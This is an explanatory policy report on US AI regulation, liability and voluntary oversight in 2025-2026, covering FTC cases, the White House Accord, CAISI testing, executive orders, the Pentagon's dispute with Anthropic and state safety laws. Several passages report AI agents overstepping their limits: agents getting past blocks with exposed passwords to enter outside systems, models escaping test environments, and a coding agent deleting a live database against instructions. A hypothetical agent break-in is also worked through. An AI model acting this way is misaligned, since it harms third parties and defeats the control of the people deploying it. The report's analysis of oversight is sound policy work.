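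The FTC has the broadest consumer protection power, and its record since 2025 is mixed. It has continued to punish false claims about AI. In February 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Later that year the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text.

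But the FTC has also withdrawn an order. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature gave users the means to deceive shoppers with fake ones. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling such a service. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. That December the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It also cited the Action Plan's instruction to review Biden-era cases.

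DoNotPay and Workado made misleading claims about their own products, while Rytr made a tool that other people could misuse. The FTC now thinks that the possibility of misuse alone is a poor basis for an order. That view is defensible, since almost any useful tool can be misused. But a frontier model that could help someone design a weapon also poses a risk of misuse by others, so the FTC has narrowed the legal theory most applicable to such a model.

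Civil rights law already covers automated decisions. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case was simple because somebody had written the age limits into the program. A model that learns from past hiring decisions may disadvantage a group without any such instruction. Lawyers usually challenge such models under disparate impact, the rule against practices that have unjustified unequal effects, which is the legal theory best suited to opaque software. Workers can still sue, but in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

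Product liability is less settled because courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Negligence claims are similarly uncertain. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging both negligence and defective design.

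State attorneys general have used consumer law against AI companies too. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records. The state alleged that the company had misled the hospitals by advertising an error rate below one in 100,000. Unsafe model testing is a more difficult case. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, attorneys general began exploring whether their laws against unfair and deceptive acts could apply to such testing, the legal news service MLex (2026) reported.

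### An agent damages a stranger's computers

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to collect competitors' prices. A wholesaler's website blocks it. The agent finds a password that somebody left in public code, logs in and copies the price list, but corrupts the wholesaler's order database along the way. Repairs and lost sales cost the wholesaler $2 million. Nobody at the retailer or the developer told the agent to break in.

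Most of this resembles what has happened. *The New York Times* reported four incidents from May and June 2026 in which OpenAI's agents tried to get into systems belonging to governments, a university and a public data service. According to *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), the agents were doing ordinary data gathering and looked for another way in after something blocked them. In one case they reached non-public files on an Australian service for health-spending statistics, though officials had no evidence that they obtained patients' records. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said that in the Hugging Face incident, the models used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, and that a person who did the same would have committed a felony.

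In the wholesaler's case, a prosecutor would start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to show that the accused knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) examines how this policy affects cases involving agents. The agent that logged in can't be a defendant because it is an AI system. A corporation can be one, but courts normally infer what a corporation knew and intended from what its people did. If no employee knew about the login, prosecutors have nobody's intent to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute to charge such hacks.

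Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, showed how odd this result is in his Senate testimony. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. His comparison makes a strong moral argument for holding the company responsible, but it adds what the legal case lacks, a person who intended the access.

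Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, thinks prosecutors may have a stronger case after repeated incidents. He told Johnson that the first company whose agent did this could say it had no idea, but by the third or fourth time nobody can say so. His argument would help show that the retailer was reckless, but it is less likely to satisfy the statute, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that this one was about to enter the wholesaler's. The case would change if managers had seen a warning that the agent was trying passwords and let it continue.

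The wholesaler could try suing under the same statute, but would face the same problem of intent. The statute's right to sue also excludes claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", which may be the wholesaler's best complaint against the developer.

An ordinary negligence suit looks more promising. The wholesaler would argue that the retailer should have limited the agent to public pages, and that after the summer of 2026 a careful company would have foreseen the danger. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) likewise describes the risk as foreseeable legal exposure and advises clients to set guardrails and keep records.

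Even so, the wholesaler might not recover the full $2 million. Many states limit negligence claims for financial losses without injury or property damage, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as property damage. The retailer would also blame the wholesaler for the exposed password, which could reduce the award. A product liability claim against the developer would raise the same dispute about data, and the wholesaler would also have to persuade the court that the model is a product and had a defect.

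A customer is often in a better position than a stranger because a customer has a contract. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* describes how an AI agent from the startup Replit deleted a user's live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. That user could argue over the terms of service and knew at once which company to complain to. The wholesaler may have no contract to rely on and may not know which company is responsible.

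The FTC and state attorneys general don't have to prove intent. Because the retailer made no promise to the wholesaler, regulators would probably call its conduct unfair rather than deceptive, and would need to show substantial injury to consumers. A court might accept a small business as a consumer, or count the injury to shoppers whose orders disappeared. The FTC generally can't collect a civil penalty for a first violation of the FTC Act, but it can order a company to change its practices and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Many state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first violation, so they are the more immediate threat.

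All of these cases depend on evidence that the wholesaler doesn't have. Its logs may show a login from a cloud computing address, but not whose agent it was or what instructions it had. The retailer has those instructions. The developer may have kept a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, unless the retailer chose zero data retention. Once the wholesaler has identified whom to sue, a court can order companies to hand over their records, but it can't recover records they never stored.

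AI companies may not know what their own systems have done. The incidents involving the US education and commerce departments took place without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), and Altman conceded that the company had not disclosed incidents as quickly as it would have liked. Australian officials criticized a delay of about three months before they heard about the incidents affecting them. Transluce found activity on other federal and state sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. A wholesaler with a corrupted database will probably find it at least as hard to trace the agent responsible as these specialists and government agencies did.

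Existing law covers the accident, mainly through negligence and state consumer law, but it helps only after the wholesaler discovers the damage, traces the agent and obtains the logs. Blanche's Justice Department is the least likely to help, because it deals mainly with crimes and under its own guidance unplanned behavior is not enough for a crime.

### What can stop a dangerous model before its release?

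Suppose instead that a developer's own tests show its new model can break into almost any corporate network, and the company plans to release it next week with weak safeguards. Fraud law doesn't apply unless the company lies for gain. Nobody has suffered an injury, so nobody can sue for negligence or a defective product. Publishing a dangerous general-purpose model is not in itself a federal crime.

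The FTC can, in principle, go to court before anyone gets hurt, because its unfairness power covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury. It can also order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of anything. It did this in September 2025 to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. These powers are a counterexample to the criticism that existing law applies only after harm is done. But the agency has to know which questions to ask and whom to ask. It would then have a week to convince a judge that a product nobody had used was likely to cause serious harm, and it has already told Rytr that the potential for misuse was not enough.

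State officials may be bolder. Florida's Republican attorney general has sought to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court determines that they are safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* If he succeeded, existing law would restrict OpenAI far more than a duty to publish a safety plan would, because one judge would decide whether a national company could continue its work. But state consumer laws may not apply that broadly. MLex reported that some observers think those laws are a poor fit for internal tests of products that a company isn't selling, and the Hugging Face hack began in such a test.

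Export control is the strongest federal power that works in advance. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required licenses for certain Anthropic models, which shows that the government can restrict access to a model before it causes an injury. Panelists quoted in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, 2026) said the administration has used these controls to pressure AI companies. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and they do not test the safety of products that Americans use at home.

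Beyond its existing enforcement powers, the federal government relies on cooperation. Under a presidential order, companies voluntarily give it early access to models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace that arrangement with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency. Another bill would let officials order the shutdown of a model that endangered lives or the economy, according to a Reuters story republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its sponsors, one from each party, evidently don't think the government can already do this reliably. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do impose some duties before anything goes wrong, but they are among the laws the administration says the country doesn't need.

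### Does the threat of liability make companies careful enough?

The administration can reply that a law can prevent accidents even if it applies only after one has happened. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will take precautions, and it knows its own systems better than any regulator does. It can also change those precautions overnight, while a regulation may take years to amend.

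Judge Learned Hand gave the classic version of this idea in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. He wrote that a person is careless when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make an accident less likely, *P* is the amount by which it reduces the probability.

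Suppose a safeguard costs a company $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. A company that would have to pay for the whole accident has good reason to buy it even if no regulator requires it.

Now suppose the company could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt. The safeguard saves it only $20 million in expected payments, since the victims would bear the rest of the loss, so the company is better off financially without the safeguard. The same is true if the company can pay in full but victims have only a one in four chance of tracing the accident to it. The expected saving is then $25 million, still less than the safeguard costs.

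The economist Steven Shavell set out these conditions in 1984, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it costs less to run because the courts get involved only when something goes wrong. Rules set in advance work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might do, or could escape being sued for it.

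Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is a good argument against letting an agency dictate technical details. But the agent incidents show how hard it can be to trace harm, and the largest possible harms would exceed what any company could pay. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, compensation would not help the people who died, and the total cost would be more than sixteen times Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, which would collapse as soon as the victims sued.

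Liability should work better for ordinary accidents. A leading developer can easily afford to pay $2 million in damages for a wholesaler's database, but would want to avoid the payment and the publicity. But smaller firms that run agents on somebody else's model may have little to lose, and a developer that released a model for anyone to download and has since gone out of business also has little to lose.

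Some scholars want to reform liability law rather than replace it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making AI developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that they pay for the larger risk while they still can. This would preserve the flexibility that the administration values. But courts have not generally awarded punitive damages on that basis, so the proposal would probably require a new statute or a considerable change in how judges apply existing rules.

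Liability and rules set in advance are also less opposed than the political argument implies. Drug companies need approval to sell a medicine, and patients can still sue them if it causes harm. For AI, a modest rule could even make lawsuits work better. If developers and the businesses that deploy agents had to keep logs and report break-ins promptly, the wholesaler could find out whose agent had corrupted its database, and a court could see what the people responsible had known. The December memo encourages companies to keep such records but does not require it.

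## What does the administration use instead of regulation?

The administration has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The two main arrangements are the Accord, which six companies signed that day, and a program in which federal experts test new models before release. No law requires a company to join either. But the government also buys AI, licenses exports and decides who may supply the military. In 2026 it used its power over military suppliers to punish a company that had refused its terms.

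### What did the companies promise in the Accord?

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

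Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
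2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The passage about hacking followed a series of incidents at the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that some of their models had gone beyond their test environments. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI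 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The four layers are a sensible response to that kind of failure. An internal safety team can't do much if executives ignore it. An outside auditor and a board committee give its warnings two more ways to reach someone with the power to act. Applying the controls during training also helps, since the July attack on Hugging Face began in a research environment, before the company had put any product on sale.

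Among the signatories, Zuckerberg said the Accord was not "the only thing that we will ever do", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks, by contrast, considered the job done.

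The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. Trump signed it about two weeks after he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a smart president.

### Who checks that the companies keep their promises?

Under the Accord, companies police themselves with the help of auditors they choose. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and companies face no penalty for breaking its four commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to "a constitution", but the comparison is weak because courts can enforce a constitution.

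At first the Accord had no deadlines either. The companies agreed on some with the administration in early December, and the White House published them on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
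| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are less useful for judging the quality of the auditors' work. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company sets its own standards. A company with weak rules could therefore pass an audit by following them.

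Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Congress has dealt with it by law. Public companies must follow common accounting standards, a federal board inspects the firms that audit them, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord provides none of these protections for AI audits.

Earlier voluntary commitments give some idea of what to expect. Seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored sixteen companies on their public conduct in 2025. The companies earned an average of 53 percent of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some may have done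 more than they published. Still, outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised, and no company was penalized for that.

Administration officials argue that existing law will give the new promises some force. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, one of Trump's appointees on AI policy, and other officials think that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law and could rival traditional government oversight.

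This argument has some merit. Suppose an auditor reports in writing to a board committee that a model keeps escaping its test environment, and the company then tells investors that its controls work well. The report, which might not exist without the Accord, would be strong evidence in a fraud case. Shareholders might also sue directors who ignored it, claiming they failed to oversee the company.

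But securities law protects investors, and a company can usually satisfy it by telling them the truth. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in the leaked prospectus for its share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning protects Anthropic from investors who might later complain that they weren't told, but it doesn't make the technology less dangerous to everyone else. Similarly, a company could disclose that its auditor had found weak controls, release the model anyway and still comply with securities law.

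Consumer law could also have some effect, because a company that falsely advertised an independent audit would be deceiving its customers. The Justice Department's December guidance to prosecutors also cites the Accord. In each case, any penalty would come from an older law that the company had also violated.

### What does the Super Intelligence Force do?

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

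The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

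The leaders divided the work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton runs a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Kupor's first task is to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries.

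Michael's reporting system would restore part of what Trump gave up when he revoked Biden's order. But Biden wanted reports before anything went wrong, while under the new system officials would mainly learn about problems that had already begun. Biden also relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, and the Force has not cited a comparable legal duty.

It has still addressed companies as though they had one. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the Force took its first "action", as Gold (2026) called it in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Stan reported that the Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility.

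The warning does not set a deadline for reporting an incident or define what counts as one, so a company that wants to comply has to guess. Companies would probably be unwise to ignore it, though, because of who sent it. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, Michael's department awards defense contracts, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. A rule with a deadline might well be easier to follow than a warning from several powerful officials.

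Kupor told Curi that the worst thing officials could do would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory system on it that had unintended consequences. His concern is reasonable for technical requirements, since a test that Congress wrote into law in 2024 would be badly out of date by now. It is less persuasive for a duty to report break-ins within a set number of days, which would make just as much sense for next year's models.

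The Force also has to settle disagreements within the administration. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor suggested that different federal agencies might regulate different parts of AI, but said it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

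### Can a company refuse to let the government test its model?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the federal government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to their models. In spring 2026 the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. By October the Commerce Department had managed reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi's sources said.

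This testing has found security weaknesses. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day, far faster than most regulatory processes could have required.

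A company can refuse to give CAISI a model, because no federal statute lets CAISI demand one. A company that cooperates can stop later, and CAISI can't block a release if a model does badly in its tests. Without a developer's help, CAISI can test only models that the public can already download or buy access to, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it evaluated in 2025.

Leading developers have good reasons to accept voluntary testing. The testers have classified knowledge about cyberattacks and weapons that a company can't get elsewhere, and a company that sells to the government wants to stay on good terms with it. These reasons are weakest for a developer that expects a bad result, or one that has fallen behind and wants to release quickly. Voluntary testing may therefore miss the models that most need it. Some members of Congress want to make testing mandatory.

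Testing just before release also comes too late to prevent incidents during internal use. A developer may use a powerful new model inside the company for months before selling it, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during that period.

### What did Trump drop in May 2026, and what did he sign in June?

In May 2026, the administration came close to asking for more access to new models. Officials had become worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The White House drafted an order on frontier AI, then abandoned it after companies complained of overregulation. About two weeks later, on June 2, Trump signed a milder version.

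Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) compares the signed order with an earlier outline. The outline asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before public release, and the signed order shortened this to 30 days. The article opens by describing the new order as an expansion of federal oversight, which is a fair description of what agencies have to do but could easily mislead readers about what companies have to do.

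The frontier-model section of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The first was to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

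Second, the agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose which partners get early access, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

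Because the terms say "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered the government a single day would still comply. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

None of this binds companies. Under section 3(c), nothing in the frontier model section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore can't use this section as its authority to require a license, but it keeps its powers under other laws. In the same month, the Commerce Department used an older statute to require export licenses for certain Anthropic models. Defense One describes section 3(c) as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements, which is broader than the text.

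Biden's order selected models by the computing power used to train them. The threshold was published, so a company could check whether its model met it, though computing power is a poor measure of danger. The new order uses an NSA test of what a model can do, which is closer to what officials care about. But the test is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency applies it equally to every company.

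Other parts of the order do impose duties on federal agencies. The agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defenses of government and military computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Companies take part voluntarily. The order also tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting, under existing laws, people who use AI to break into computers.

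### What must companies do to sell AI to the government?

The administration has set clearer conditions for its own suppliers. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed three orders on AI. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* described them as efforts to support the industry, build infrastructure and prevent ideological bias in government tools. The White House published the third order as "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

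The order directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when people ask it for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion.

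Agencies must write these principles into their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier violated them and didn't fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the system. Under the order, companies can show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and agencies must avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

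A company that dislikes these terms can sell elsewhere, but the terms may also affect other customers, because developing a separate model for the government is expensive and a company might instead adjust the version it sells to everyone. The standard is also hard to apply consistently. Officials can check a date or a statistic, but they will disagree about whether a summary of the abortion debate is neutral.

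Through the order, the administration is writing detailed requirements for AI outputs into contracts, only six months after it revoked a reporting duty as onerous. The order does not make the federal government a regulator of everything a chatbot says. The administration treats contract requirements differently from the reporting duty partly because the government has much more legal freedom to set terms for its suppliers than for the public, and partly because of which risks it takes most seriously.

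### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, took the harshest action against an American AI company in this period. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

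Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. He threatened either to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply chain risk. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the second that it was a danger to national defense. Amodei refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

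In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never publicly applied to an American company. Congress had written the underlying laws to keep enemies from sabotaging military systems, for example by hiding malicious code in equipment. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but left them free to use it for other customers.

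Anthropic sued on March 9 and had to file in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both the designation challenged in her court and Trump's instruction to the agencies. She found that Anthropic was likely to win and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She reasoned that if officials were worried about relying on Claude, they could simply have stopped using it.

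On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on the second designation, refusing to suspend it but putting the case on a fast schedule. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair later. But the country was at war with Iran, and they were unwilling to interfere with how the military obtained AI while they considered the case. As a result, other agencies could use Claude again, while the Pentagon could still keep it out of military contracts.

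Neither decision was a final ruling on whether the designation was lawful. Lin's decision is the stronger guide to that question because she examined the evidence of retaliation in detail, while the appeals court mainly compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued. The appeals court's decision better indicates how much protection a company can expect during a war.

The department has since reduced its dependence on any single supplier. In May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, and Anthropic was not one of them.

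In June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, said it ensures that, without prior approval, "no entity can disable or degrade" a system that soldiers depend on, the Miami Herald reported. The memorandum also gives Hegseth 90 days to update the military's policy on autonomous weapons and bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

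That last restriction bans only unlawful surveillance, so it covers less than Anthropic's similar condition. Amodei had objected to surveillance that may be legal, such as buying records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers and using AI to combine them into a profile of each person.

### Is "deregulatory" the right word for this record?

A company that develops a frontier model and sells it only to American businesses has fewer federal AI duties than it had in January 2025. Trump ended the reporting requirement and has signed no order that makes developers test their models or delay releasing them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the Accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

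The word is much less accurate for companies that export their technology or sell to the government. They may need a license for a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, or may have to prove that their chatbot is ideologically neutral. Officials have also made unusual deals. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses, although Congress had not passed a law setting such a charge.

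Civil liberties groups have objected to this use of power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the San Francisco case. They argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model will do, and that the government may not use its purchasing power to punish those choices. Separately, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that people's privacy should not depend on negotiations between an AI company and the Pentagon, and that Congress should write the limits into law.

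The agreement between these two organizations is notable because they often disagree about regulating companies. Their concern also applies beyond the Anthropic case. When officials rely on warnings and threats instead of regulations that companies can read in advance, a company may learn of a limit only after crossing it.

The government responded in court that it had acted because of Anthropic's conduct, not its opinions. Its lawyers argued that refusing a contract term is a business decision, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and that a supplier able to alter or switch off its model could endanger soldiers during an operation. On this view, elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools within the law, and a private company shouldn't be able to veto those decisions.

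The government is right about much of this. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to approve each target, and the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But Trump and Hegseth went further than ending the contract. They told contractors to stop dealing with the company at all, and told civilian agencies that had no such dispute to stop using Claude. Concern about a model failing in combat is not a reason for a civilian agency such as the Department of Agriculture to give it up.

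Courts can correct an excess like this, as Judge Lin did within a month, but only if someone is willing to sue. Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue from other customers and could afford to fight the government. A startup that relied on one federal contract would have more reason to accept the terms, and then no judge would review them.

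## What do the state safety laws require?

California already requires some of what AI companies promised in the Accord, and New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. These three states' laws address catastrophes that the most capable models might cause. Colorado's law on automated decisions covers more everyday matters such as hiring (see "What happened when the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law?").

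The three safety laws mostly require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to officials. A company doesn't need a state's approval to release a model.

### Why did California choose disclosure over licensing?

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, was stricter. It would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to a September 2026 report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It would also have prohibited some releases and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his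 objection that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

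The reasoning starts from what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a rule written too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies also know much more about their models than officials do. So the state should first make companies reveal what they know and give officials ways to check it. If the evidence shows that stricter rules are needed, legislators will be better able to write them. One of the report's historical examples was the tobacco industry, which knew about the dangers of smoking long before it admitted them.

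Licensing demands much more of a regulator than disclosure does. Before a state office could approve a model, it would have to choose the tests, decide what counts as passing and defend both choices in court. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that there is still no agreed standard for dangerous behavior in AI models. With the wrong test, a licensing office could hold up safe models and approve dangerous ones, while a badly designed disclosure rule mostly wastes staff time.

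But a company can publish a bad plan. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", not demonstrated safety. That is a little harsh, because companies must also report test results and accidents, but it is right about the central duty. Disclosure helps only if the state receives useful evidence and legislators act on it. Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but say SB 53 should not be the final step. One of them, Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic.

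Newsom did sign SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. It partly addresses his earlier objection by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

### Which companies do the laws cover, and what must they do?

New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. A company that trains a general-purpose model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it also exceeds the revenue threshold. Later fine-tuning counts toward the model's computing total, and affiliates' revenue counts toward the company's total. The enacted texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match almost word for word on this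 point.

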